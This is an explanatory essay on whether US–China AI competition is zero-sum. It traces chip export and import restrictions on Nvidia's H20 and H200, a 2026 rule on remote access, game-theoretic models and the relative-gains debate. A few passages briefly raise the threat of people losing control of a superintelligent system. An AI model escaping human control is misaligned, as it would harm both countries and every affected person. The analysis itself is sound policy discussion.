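# Whether US–China competition in AI is zero-sum, and when both countries can rationally restrict the same technology

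## What have the two countries restricted, and what would make their competition zero-sum?

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models, and both governments restrict trade in the processors that train and run them. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the most capable AI chips to China, and for most of that time the department's default was to refuse. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy an Nvidia chip that Washington had just put back on sale, and in 2026 they held back imports of a far better Nvidia chip. Most AI developers use processors from Nvidia, an American company.

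By November 2026, about 600,000 of the better chips, Nvidia's H200s, were in storage in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing had not yet approved large-scale imports to the mainland, Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Talk of an AI race often assumes that the competition is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one country gains, the other loses. If that were true of a chip sale, only one of the two governments could have a good reason to block it. A sale that strengthened China would weaken the United States by the same amount, so Washington should block it and Beijing should welcome it. The reverse would hold for a sale that weakened China. But both governments have stood in the way, so the pile of chips in Hong Kong is hard to explain if the sale is zero-sum. One of them may have misjudged its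 own interests, or the sale may not be zero-sum. The two governments may also have been blocking different things, or blocking them at different times, which can only be checked with dates and numbers.

### Players, payoffs and the zero-sum test

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *player* is anyone who makes one of those choices. A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including money, security, prestige and the risk of disaster. A government can therefore raise its own payoff by giving up billions in export revenue to hold back a rival, if it values holding the rival back more than the revenue. Treating "the United States" or "China" as one player is a strained simplification here, because Nvidia wants to sell chips and Alibaba wants to buy them regardless of what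 their governments prefer.

In a *zero-sum game* the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. The total need not be zero; two people dividing a fixed sum of money are playing a zero-sum game too. Suppose Washington decides whether to allow a chip sale and Beijing decides whether its companies may buy. With invented numbers, and the American payoff first in each cell, a zero-sum version might look like this:

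| | China lets its companies buy | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **US allows the sale** | −3, +3 | 0, 0 |
| **US blocks the sale** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The chip is sold only in the top left cell, because a sale needs both governments' consent. In that cell, China gains 3 and the United States loses 3, so the United States should block the sale and China should let its companies buy. If the signs were reversed, the United States should allow the sale and China should block it. The sale can't be bad for both countries if their payoffs add up to zero.

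A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, provided that players may choose at random. Here, "US blocks, China lets its companies buy" is an equilibrium because Washington would drop from 0 to −3 by allowing the sale, and Beijing gets 0 whatever it does. "US blocks, China refuses" is also an equilibrium, because once one government has blocked the sale, the other's decision has no effect.

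Two countries in a zero-sum competition can both ban the same sale, as long as one ban has no effect because the other already blocks the sale. But the competition is not zero-sum if both countries would lose from the sale and each would block it even if the other allowed it. The evidence that matters is therefore what each government did while the other was willing to trade.

In a *mixed-motive game* the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The economist Thomas Schelling made the term familiar in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and most dealings between countries fit it. Take two countries that must each pick a technical standard for some new equipment:

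| | China picks the American standard | China picks the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| **US picks the American standard** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US picks the Chinese standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each country prefers its own standard, so their interests conflict, but each would rather adopt the other's standard than end up with equipment that cannot connect. Their payoffs total 5 when the standards match and 0 when they don't, so the game is not zero-sum. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the table doesn't determine which one the countries will reach.

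If both players prefer some outcome A to some outcome B, the game is not zero-sum, whatever units are used to measure their payoffs. This test needs only each player's rankings, which is useful because nobody knows how many units of American satisfaction equal one Chinese unit. For the whole AI competition to be zero-sum, Washington and Beijing would have to disagree about every pair of outcomes, including those involving chip sales, accidents, wars and treaties. Hostility alone does not meet this demanding condition, because two enemies who would both rather avoid a war are in a mixed-motive game. A narrower contest within the larger one can still be zero-sum, as when two companies fight over shares of a market whose size is fixed.

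### What an AI chip is, and why compute matters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. An ordinary computer's main processor works through a few streams of instructions at a time, while an AI chip carries out thousands of multiplications at once. The chip sits beside very fast memory because it would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers as the model works through a vast body of examples. For the largest models, a developer links many thousands of chips and runs them for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes chip time for every answer. *Compute* is the capacity available for training and inference. A developer short of compute trains smaller models, or trains them more slowly, and serves fewer customers. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a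 survey of Chinese commentary, Georgetown University student analysts Wang and Delach set out the case for buying American chips, which is that Chinese firms have the ideas and the engineers but lack computing power at scale.

American regulators grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the H200 scores about 15,800, and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400. Their memory speeds are much closer, which is why the H20 was better at running models than its score suggests. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and then Rubin.

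### The American controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China. The bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it would refuse them unless the applicant made a case for approval. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced semiconductors, and it required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese plants produce them. The stated aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for its military, weapons design and surveillance.

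Export controls based on a performance threshold encourage companies to build chips just under it. Nvidia did so with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, set new thresholds that covered both. It also extended licensing requirements to dozens of other countries and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so that Chinese firms could not avoid the controls by taking delivery through foreign subsidiaries.

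In the same document, the bureau replied to public comments on the 2022 rule. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American suppliers. The bureau answered that it shared the concern about putting American firms at a disadvantage and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. Other commenters asked for more time before such rules took effect, and the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. So by 2023 officials already expected Chinese companies to respond by stockpiling in the short run and perhaps by buying elsewhere in the long run.

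In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed a tiered licensing system on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though it formally remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

### The H20: banned, allowed, then unwanted

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall under the 2023 thresholds, and it sold well. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, puts 2024 sales at hundreds of thousands of chips, worth $12 billion to $15 billion. Demand rose again in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hurried to buy H20s to run them.

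In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would grant licences after all. President Trump defended that decision in August by calling the chip "obsolete".

By then Beijing had turned against the H20. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, hidden features that might let an outsider track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese authorities told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security. According to Brookings, Nvidia sold no H20s under the new policy, and it stopped making them.

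Washington blocked sales of the H20 in April, when Chinese companies were eager to buy it, and reversed the ban about three months later. Beijing then refused the chip, even though Washington was willing to sell it. Each government acted while the other side was open to trade, so each ban blocked sales that could otherwise have happened. If both judgements were right about the same chip in the same circumstances, the sale would have hurt both countries and could not have been zero-sum. But Washington had dropped its objection by the time Beijing raised its own. The H20 case alone therefore cannot rule out a zero-sum explanation, in which American officials were wrong to block the sale in April and right to allow it in July, and China was then right to refuse it.

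### The H200: a licence to sell and no permission to buy

On 8 December 2025 the United States announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China, on condition that the US government receive 25 per cent of the revenue. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 is much more powerful. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X fall below both limits, but Blackwell chips do not.

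The conditions were strict. An exporter had to certify that:

- American customers would face no delay in their own orders, and that the exports would not take up factory capacity needed for their chips;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what American customers had received;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
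- an independent laboratory, with headquarters in the United States, would test samples from every shipment there before it left.

The easier policy also applied only to chips shipped from the United States. TSMC, the contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip bound for China under these terms had to go through the United States first.

Washington capped chip sales to China at half of American volumes rather than banning them or leaving them uncapped. This suggests that it did not think every chip sold to China did net harm, but did not see the chips as an ordinary export either. The bureau said it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed American capability or supply, so some sales were acceptable as long as the United States stayed ahead. That position would be odd in a zero-sum game, but it is natural for a government that wants the revenue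 and also worries about the gap.

Chinese officials sent mixed signals. According to Wang and Delach, Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s early in 2026, but considered requiring each buyer to also take a quota of domestic chips. The companies did not use those approvals to place orders. The American side also caused delay, as the State Department was pressing in early February for tighter terms and a security review before any customer received a licence. By May Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Brookings found that none had been sold an H200 by the middle of that month. Trump said China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own chips.

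The Brookings commentary concluded in June that American firms had no share of the Chinese AI chip market and no prospect of recovering their old position. In July, however, Chinese officials told companies that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to the technology publication The Information. Total approvals were likely to stay under 200,000, and companies were told to give preference to Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A week later, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's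 forecast still included no revenue from Chinese data centres.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The products had no buyers in May. The sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's resignation, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and that its forecast included none. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

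The $2.4 billion cannot be the revenue from the chips in Hong Kong, because spread over 600,000 chips it would come to only $4,000 each. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules still keep out of China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These prices are good evidence that the restrictions limit supply and that Chinese companies wanted the chips despite their government's reluctance. AsiaOne reported that several large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by then, and that small quantities had come in through intermediaries.

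Set side by side, the two chips have been through nearly every combination of permission and refusal:

| Period | Chip | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | allowed | allowed | hundreds of thousands sold |
| April to July 2025 | H20 | blocked | allowed | sales stopped |
| After July 2025 | H20 | allowed | told companies not to buy | no sales |
| January to mid-May 2026 | H200 | allowed under licence, with a cap | approved some purchases, then held back | no sales |
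| August to October 2026 | H200 | allowed under licence, with a cap | let in small lots | $2.4 billion of Hopper sales |

In these two histories, the governments never both imposed a complete ban on a chip that the other was ready to trade. Both limited the quantity of H200s, and China's limit was tighter. Washington would have let each approved company have up to 100,000 chips, while Beijing let the large companies import about a tenth of that. These limits are less puzzling than two complete bans would be, but they still need explaining, because both governments could have allowed more trade in the H200 and chose not to.

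Nvidia also had products other than the H200 to sell. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. A claim about the Chinese market for American chips that is true of one product can therefore be badly wrong about another.

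### Renting chips abroad

While the two governments argued over which chips could enter China, Chinese companies could rent them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips legally and rent time on them to a Chinese developer over the network. Megaspeed International built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. For a developer, this was almost as good as having the chips at home, and because the chips never entered China, it avoided both Washington's export controls and Beijing's import restrictions.

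The Commerce Department filed a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

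The threshold of twelve million is too low for any serious training effort. It equals the combined score of about 760 H200s, and several Chinese internet companies had recently imported about 10,000 each.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made by foreign manufacturers such as TSMC, and it finally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

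The rule may not reflect a single American view of the payoffs, because different parts of the government wanted different rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally drafts such rules and sends them to other departments for comment. According to the bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House forced it to give in.

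### Where the Chinese companies' money is going

The effects showed within weeks. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot AI warned that without foreign computing the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. On 2 December, Reuters reported that China's three largest buyers were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, roughly $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. It was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of it if it lost all access. Its likely suppliers are Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on chips they design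 themselves, and ByteDance will keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

Beijing had been trying to bring about this kind of shift by restricting imports, and the American rule pushed in the same direction. The rule served Washington's aim of slowing Chinese AI developers, and it was likely to bring Chinese chipmakers billions of dollars in orders, as Beijing wanted its own restrictions to do. In the short run, the companies caught between the two governments had the clearest complaint. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

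It is unclear how much of the money Chinese chipmakers can absorb. Reuters' sources said domestic factories cannot keep up with demand. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding its output. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and has been steering them towards much older processes. Some of the planned spending may therefore not happen. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. As of 2 December, the three companies had not decided how much to move because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

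## Which gains from AI does one country win at the other's expense?

The two governments disagree about whether the competition is zero-sum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as typical of American talk of a race. Chinese officials reject the zero-sum view. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). In August another spokesperson, Lin Jian, asked all parties to "abandon the zero-sum mentality" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). A month later China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the relationship should be a race and not "a wrestle in which one either wins or loses" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain'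 around AI*, 2026).

These statements are weak evidence of what either government believes. China wants American chip controls lifted, so it would call for cooperation whether or not it thought the contest was zero-sum. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that American politicians and companies present AI as a zero-sum contest in order to resist safety rules at home. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

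Agreements between the governments are better evidence. *The Business Times*' "Under human control" (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September 2026, President Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs. But Xie said that the two sides also held their first AI Dialogue during the visit, planned another round for November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If both governments prefer having that channel to not having it, the AI competition as a whole is not zero-sum. That settles very little, since even bitter enemies can both benefit from a hotline. Considering each thing at stake separately is more useful.

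### What the two countries are competing for

US and Chinese interests are most opposed over military advantage, because any lead one country gains puts the other behind. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. A country with either ability might no longer fear nuclear retaliation, and its rival would then lose the protection that the threat of retaliation provides.

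A war, by contrast, would hurt both countries. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could overestimate its own strength and enter a war expecting to win. Faster, more automated weapons would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that one open question before the September summit was how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. An arms competition can therefore leave both countries less safe even while one is ahead.

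Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one country's gain in share is a loss for others, but a country can lose share and still earn more if the market grows. If American companies went from 90 per cent of a $100 billion market to 60 per cent of a $300 billion one, their sales would double. Political influence probably depends more on market share than on revenue. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 interview, the historian Chris Miller compared AI to phones and cloud services. He argued that if the United States or third countries came to rely on Chinese AI providers, America would have less political influence and China more. In his view, Americans who want to sell chips to China and those who want to withhold them both accept this, but disagree about which policy would prevent that reliance.

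Technical standards are a mixed-motive game, as in the earlier example, but governments can make the contest more zero-sum than it has to be. Lin Jian was responding to a report that Washington planned to tell members of its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative" initiatives. China is promoting its own initiative, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If third countries can join both, neither power loses them, but under an exclusivity rule each country that joins one side's initiative is unavailable to the other.

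Economic growth is much less zero-sum. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients sooner takes nothing from American patients, and may add to demand for American drugs. Miller said that American strategy "hasn't been to try to make China poorer", and that Washington was concerned with who led in technology. But a richer country can also afford a stronger military. How much either country's growth harms the other therefore depends on how much of that growth is turned into military or political power.

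Scientists in both countries can use a published result. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* cites a Georgetown University database with 47,715 articles co-written by Chinese and American researchers, against 18,400 for the next most frequent pairing, American and British. These figures show that researchers found the collaboration worthwhile, which doesn't necessarily mean their governments gained from it. They also leave out whatever companies and armies keep secret, and the joint work has been declining. Talent is more contested than papers because a scientist can usually work full-time in only one country. The same article describes research by Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues, covering more than 350,000 AI scientists, which found that most of those who moved to China came from the United States and most of those who moved to the United States came from China.

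Finally, both countries share much of the danger from accidents and misuse. An engineered virus would spread across borders, and if people lost control of a superintelligent system, it would matter little which country had built it. Each government would still prefer that the other slow down to reduce the danger, but that conflict is compatible with a very large common interest in reducing it.

### Could one country win for good?

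The strongest case that the competition is close to zero-sum rests on a military lead that is both decisive and lasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this case in a June 2024 essay. In his argument, AI first takes over AI research, so each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. Next, the leader turns that technology into weapons that defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. The leader could then stop the rival from ever catching up, and the rival would keep only what the leader allowed.

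If every step of the argument held, almost everything else, including growth and science, would depend on who came first. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, recommended in 2024 that Washington start a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get there. Yet Aschenbrenner did not treat the contest as purely zero-sum. He wanted a comfortable lead partly so that the United States could give up some of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. That plan assumes both countries would prefer some arrangements to a reckless race.

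Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that the leader could get through the dangerous period peacefully. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose everything might attack first, just as the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Other analysts expect spying to erase the leader's advantage before the leader can use it. A country that reaches superintelligence first by neglecting safety may also lose control of the system, in which case neither country wins.

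Abiri objects that leads in AI do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure is from 2025 and is based on test scores, so it is poor evidence about a future in which AI has greatly sped up research. Policy can also lengthen a lead, as Moonshot AI's warning of slower releases suggests.

Most of this disagreement is about whether a temporary lead in software can become a permanent lead in military power, which nobody has seen happen. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can still doubt that it would happen, because new ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they become weapons, and the rival is working on countermeasures in the meantime.

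### Why a partner's larger gain can be a threat

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued over a more general form of this problem, in which a country may refuse a deal that benefits both sides because the other side would benefit more. Joseph Grieco defended this concern as reasonable in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). No authority stands above states to protect them from each other, so a partner's extra wealth or technology today may become an enemy's extra strength later. Grieco argued that a state will therefore turn down large *absolute gains*, the benefits it would receive itself, if it expects its partner to gain more. A state's *relative gain* is how much it benefits compared with its partner.

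A simple formula captures the idea:

**U = own gain − r × rival's gain**

U is how much a country values an outcome compared with no deal, and r is the weight it puts on what its rival gets. A country with r = 0 ignores what its rival gets, while one with r = 0.5 dislikes a dollar for the rival half as much as it likes a dollar for itself.

Suppose an outcome gives the United States a gain of *a* and China a gain of *b*, and each country subtracts *r* times the other's gain from its own. The American payoff is then *a* − *rb* and the Chinese payoff is *b* − *ra*, which sum to (1 − *r*)(*a* + *b*). If *r* = 1, the sum is zero for every outcome, so the game is zero-sum. If *r* is less than 1, there is always some outcome that both countries prefer to no deal. For example, an outcome that gives each country the same positive gain *g* is worth (1 − *r*)*g* to each, which is above zero.

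In a hypothetical programme of medical research with AI, the United States gains $4 billion and China gains $6 billion. In a second version, China pays $1 billion more of the cost and the United States pays $1 billion less, so each gains $5 billion. The table lists the American payoff first, in billions of dollars.

| Weight on rival's gain | Gains of 4 and 6 | Gains of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |
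| r = 0.5 | 1, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| r = 0.8 | −0.8, 2.8 | 1, 1 |
| r = 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

With r = 0.5, both countries would accept the original programme even though China gains more from it. The United States would refuse it once r passes two-thirds, but at r = 0.8 both would still accept the version with equal gains. In general, both countries benefit when the ratio of their gains lies between r and 1/r. At r = 0.8, this means neither can gain more than 1.25 times what the other gains. As r rises, fewer deals qualify and the gains must be divided more evenly, but some deals still benefit both countries until r reaches 1.

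The formula also applies to losses. If an AI disaster cost each country $1 trillion, both payoffs would be zero at r = 1, so neither government would care whether it happened. At r = 0.9, each payoff would be −$100 billion, and both would want to prevent it. I doubt that any official in either capital is indifferent to a disaster as long as the rival suffers equally, so r = 1 can't describe how they weigh every outcome.

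Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. This is the closest thing to an exception, but officials could accept that risk and still think a shared disaster would be harmful. If racing were sure to save a country from second place, accepting a 10 per cent risk of disaster would make sense whenever second place was at least a tenth as bad as the disaster. Two governments could both reason this way and still prefer that neither ran the risk.

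Payoffs can be added only if they share a common unit, a problem raised in *zero sum is a misnomer*, a post on constant-sum games. The example uses dollars. Without a common unit, an r of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. The two countries may also have different weights. Their rankings of outcomes are exactly opposed when the weights multiply to 1, as with 1 and 1, or 2 and 0.5. If the product is smaller, both can gain. If the United States had a weight of 1 and China had a weight of 0.5, they could still make deals in which the United States gained more than China but less than twice as much.

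In Grieco's version, a state's payoff is its own gain minus *k* times the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Apart from scale, this is the formula above with r = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1 gives an r of 0.5, and a *k* of 9 gives 0.9. No finite *k* gives an r of 1, so even very fearful states of the kind Grieco describes are not quite in a zero-sum game.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, similarly showed that the formula can contradict Grieco's verbal argument. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, the verbal argument implies that the state should refuse, because its partner gets 35 more. With *k* = 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected what happens if there is no deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains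 far more. An agreement that prevented an AI catastrophe would be attractive for the same reason, whichever country gained more.

### What makes the fear stronger or weaker

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepted that states might care about relative gains, but showed that this concern impedes cooperation between two states and matters much less when there are more. Suppose the United States gives relative gains the maximum weight of 1, so it subtracts its rivals' average gain from its own. With China as the only rival, the original medical programme is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the United States. If there is also a third power, equally threatening, which gains nothing from the programme, the rivals' average gain falls to 3. The programme is then worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the United States should join. If it refused, it would avoid falling behind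 China but would give up a lead over the third power.

Snidal found that, even between two states, relative gains have far less effect if the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the real argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. Both replies appear in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993).

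Snidal's more hopeful result fits only part of the competition in AI. At the frontier, really only two countries compete, and the fear that a rival will gain more is strongest when there are only two. Many more countries compete in the markets for AI services and in standard-setting, so a government that refuses every deal with its main rival may lose ground to the others. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers and technology companies that want to build AI systems outside the rivalry.

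I think Powell (1991), *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, is the contribution that bears most directly on AI. In Powell's model, states care only about how well they do themselves, not about relative gains, but they may be able to use force. When a state would lose little by fighting, it can use a larger gain from cooperation against its partner, so the partner won't cooperate in the first place. When it would lose too much for fighting to be worthwhile, its larger gain doesn't threaten the partner, and the two can cooperate. The states' preferences are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes result from how much they would lose by fighting.

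On this view, r is something to explain. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's guide to the debate for students, criticizes both camps for arguing for years over what to assume about states' motives instead of asking what makes a state care about its rival's gains. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to worry about a rival's gains.

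Powell's argument suggests a fairly low r between the United States and China on most things, because both have nuclear weapons and would lose far more in a war than they could win. It also explains why Aschenbrenner's scenario is so alarming. If AI made it possible to disarm a nuclear power with acceptable losses, force would become usable again, and any gain that brought one country closer to this ability would threaten the other. A single r for the whole rivalry is therefore too crude. The weight could be close to 1 for a system that tracks submarines and close to 0 for a cancer drug. Choosing a weight for general-purpose AI is difficult because the same model may help with both.

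### How large is r in practice?

Nobody has measured r for either government, so the evidence is indirect. Washington's cap on H200 sales suggests a value between 0 and 1. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. The loosening could also reflect successful lobbying by Nvidia, in which case it is weaker evidence of how the government as a whole values China's gains.

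China's behaviour can also be read in two ways. Miller argued in 2025 that Xi did not seem convinced that advanced AI would decide the future. Miller's best evidence was that SMIC still used much of its most advanced production for smartphone processors. Beijing has since limited H200 imports, which also seems strange for a government that believes a few years in second place would be fatal. But a government that expected a long contest might accept slower models now to have its own chip factories later.

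*Motivations for choice*, an experimental study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found that how much people cared about relative gains depended on their beliefs, their opponent and the situation. Some participants tried to beat the other player when they stood to gain, but considered only their own result when they faced losses. If governments behave similarly, they should find it easier to cooperate against disasters than to divide markets. This is only a hint, though, because the participants were individuals and their losses were not catastrophic.

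The agreements so far are consistent with an r that is fairly high but below 1. An incident channel benefits both sides about equally and gives neither much new power. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. But low trust, rather than a high r, could also explain why there are so few agreements, since a government may want a broad deal and still expect the other to cheat. PBS News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) that each country sees the other as the problem.

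The value of second place matters at least as much as r. According to Foreign Affairs, neither government has a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. For now, a country in second place would still have its nuclear weapons, its own AI companies, and most of the economic benefits of using AI, including what it could copy from the leader. Second place is therefore valuable enough that coming first is not worth risking a catastrophe. That would change if AI began to threaten the survival of nuclear forces, for instance by reliably tracking missile submarines, or if the leader's progress accelerated so sharply that the follower could no longer copy it in time.

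## Why would one country refuse to sell a chip and the other refuse to buy it?

Both companies gain from a chip sale, or they would not agree to it. Nvidia makes a profit, and a buyer such as Alibaba gets a processor worth more to it than the price. Their governments can still lose, because the sale has effects beyond the two companies. The US government worries that the chips will strengthen a rival. The Chinese government worries that reliance on American chips will give the US leverage over Chinese companies, since the US could cut off the supply or set conditions for continuing it.

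### When a sale strengthens a rival

Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke blowing over the neighbours, an *externality*. In *Power Politics and International Trade*, Gowa and Mansfield (1993) argued that trade between countries has *security externalities* because it makes both partners richer, and a richer country can spend more on its military. Selling to an ally therefore makes the seller safer, while selling to an adversary makes it less safe. Gowa and Mansfield concluded that free trade is more likely between allies than between members of opposing alliances.

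Trade in most goods adds to military power slowly. If China saved money by importing cheaper soybeans, the gain would have to pass through taxes and budgets before it reached the armed forces. But an AI chip can do military work directly, such as picking out targets in satellite images, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing that or recommending videos.

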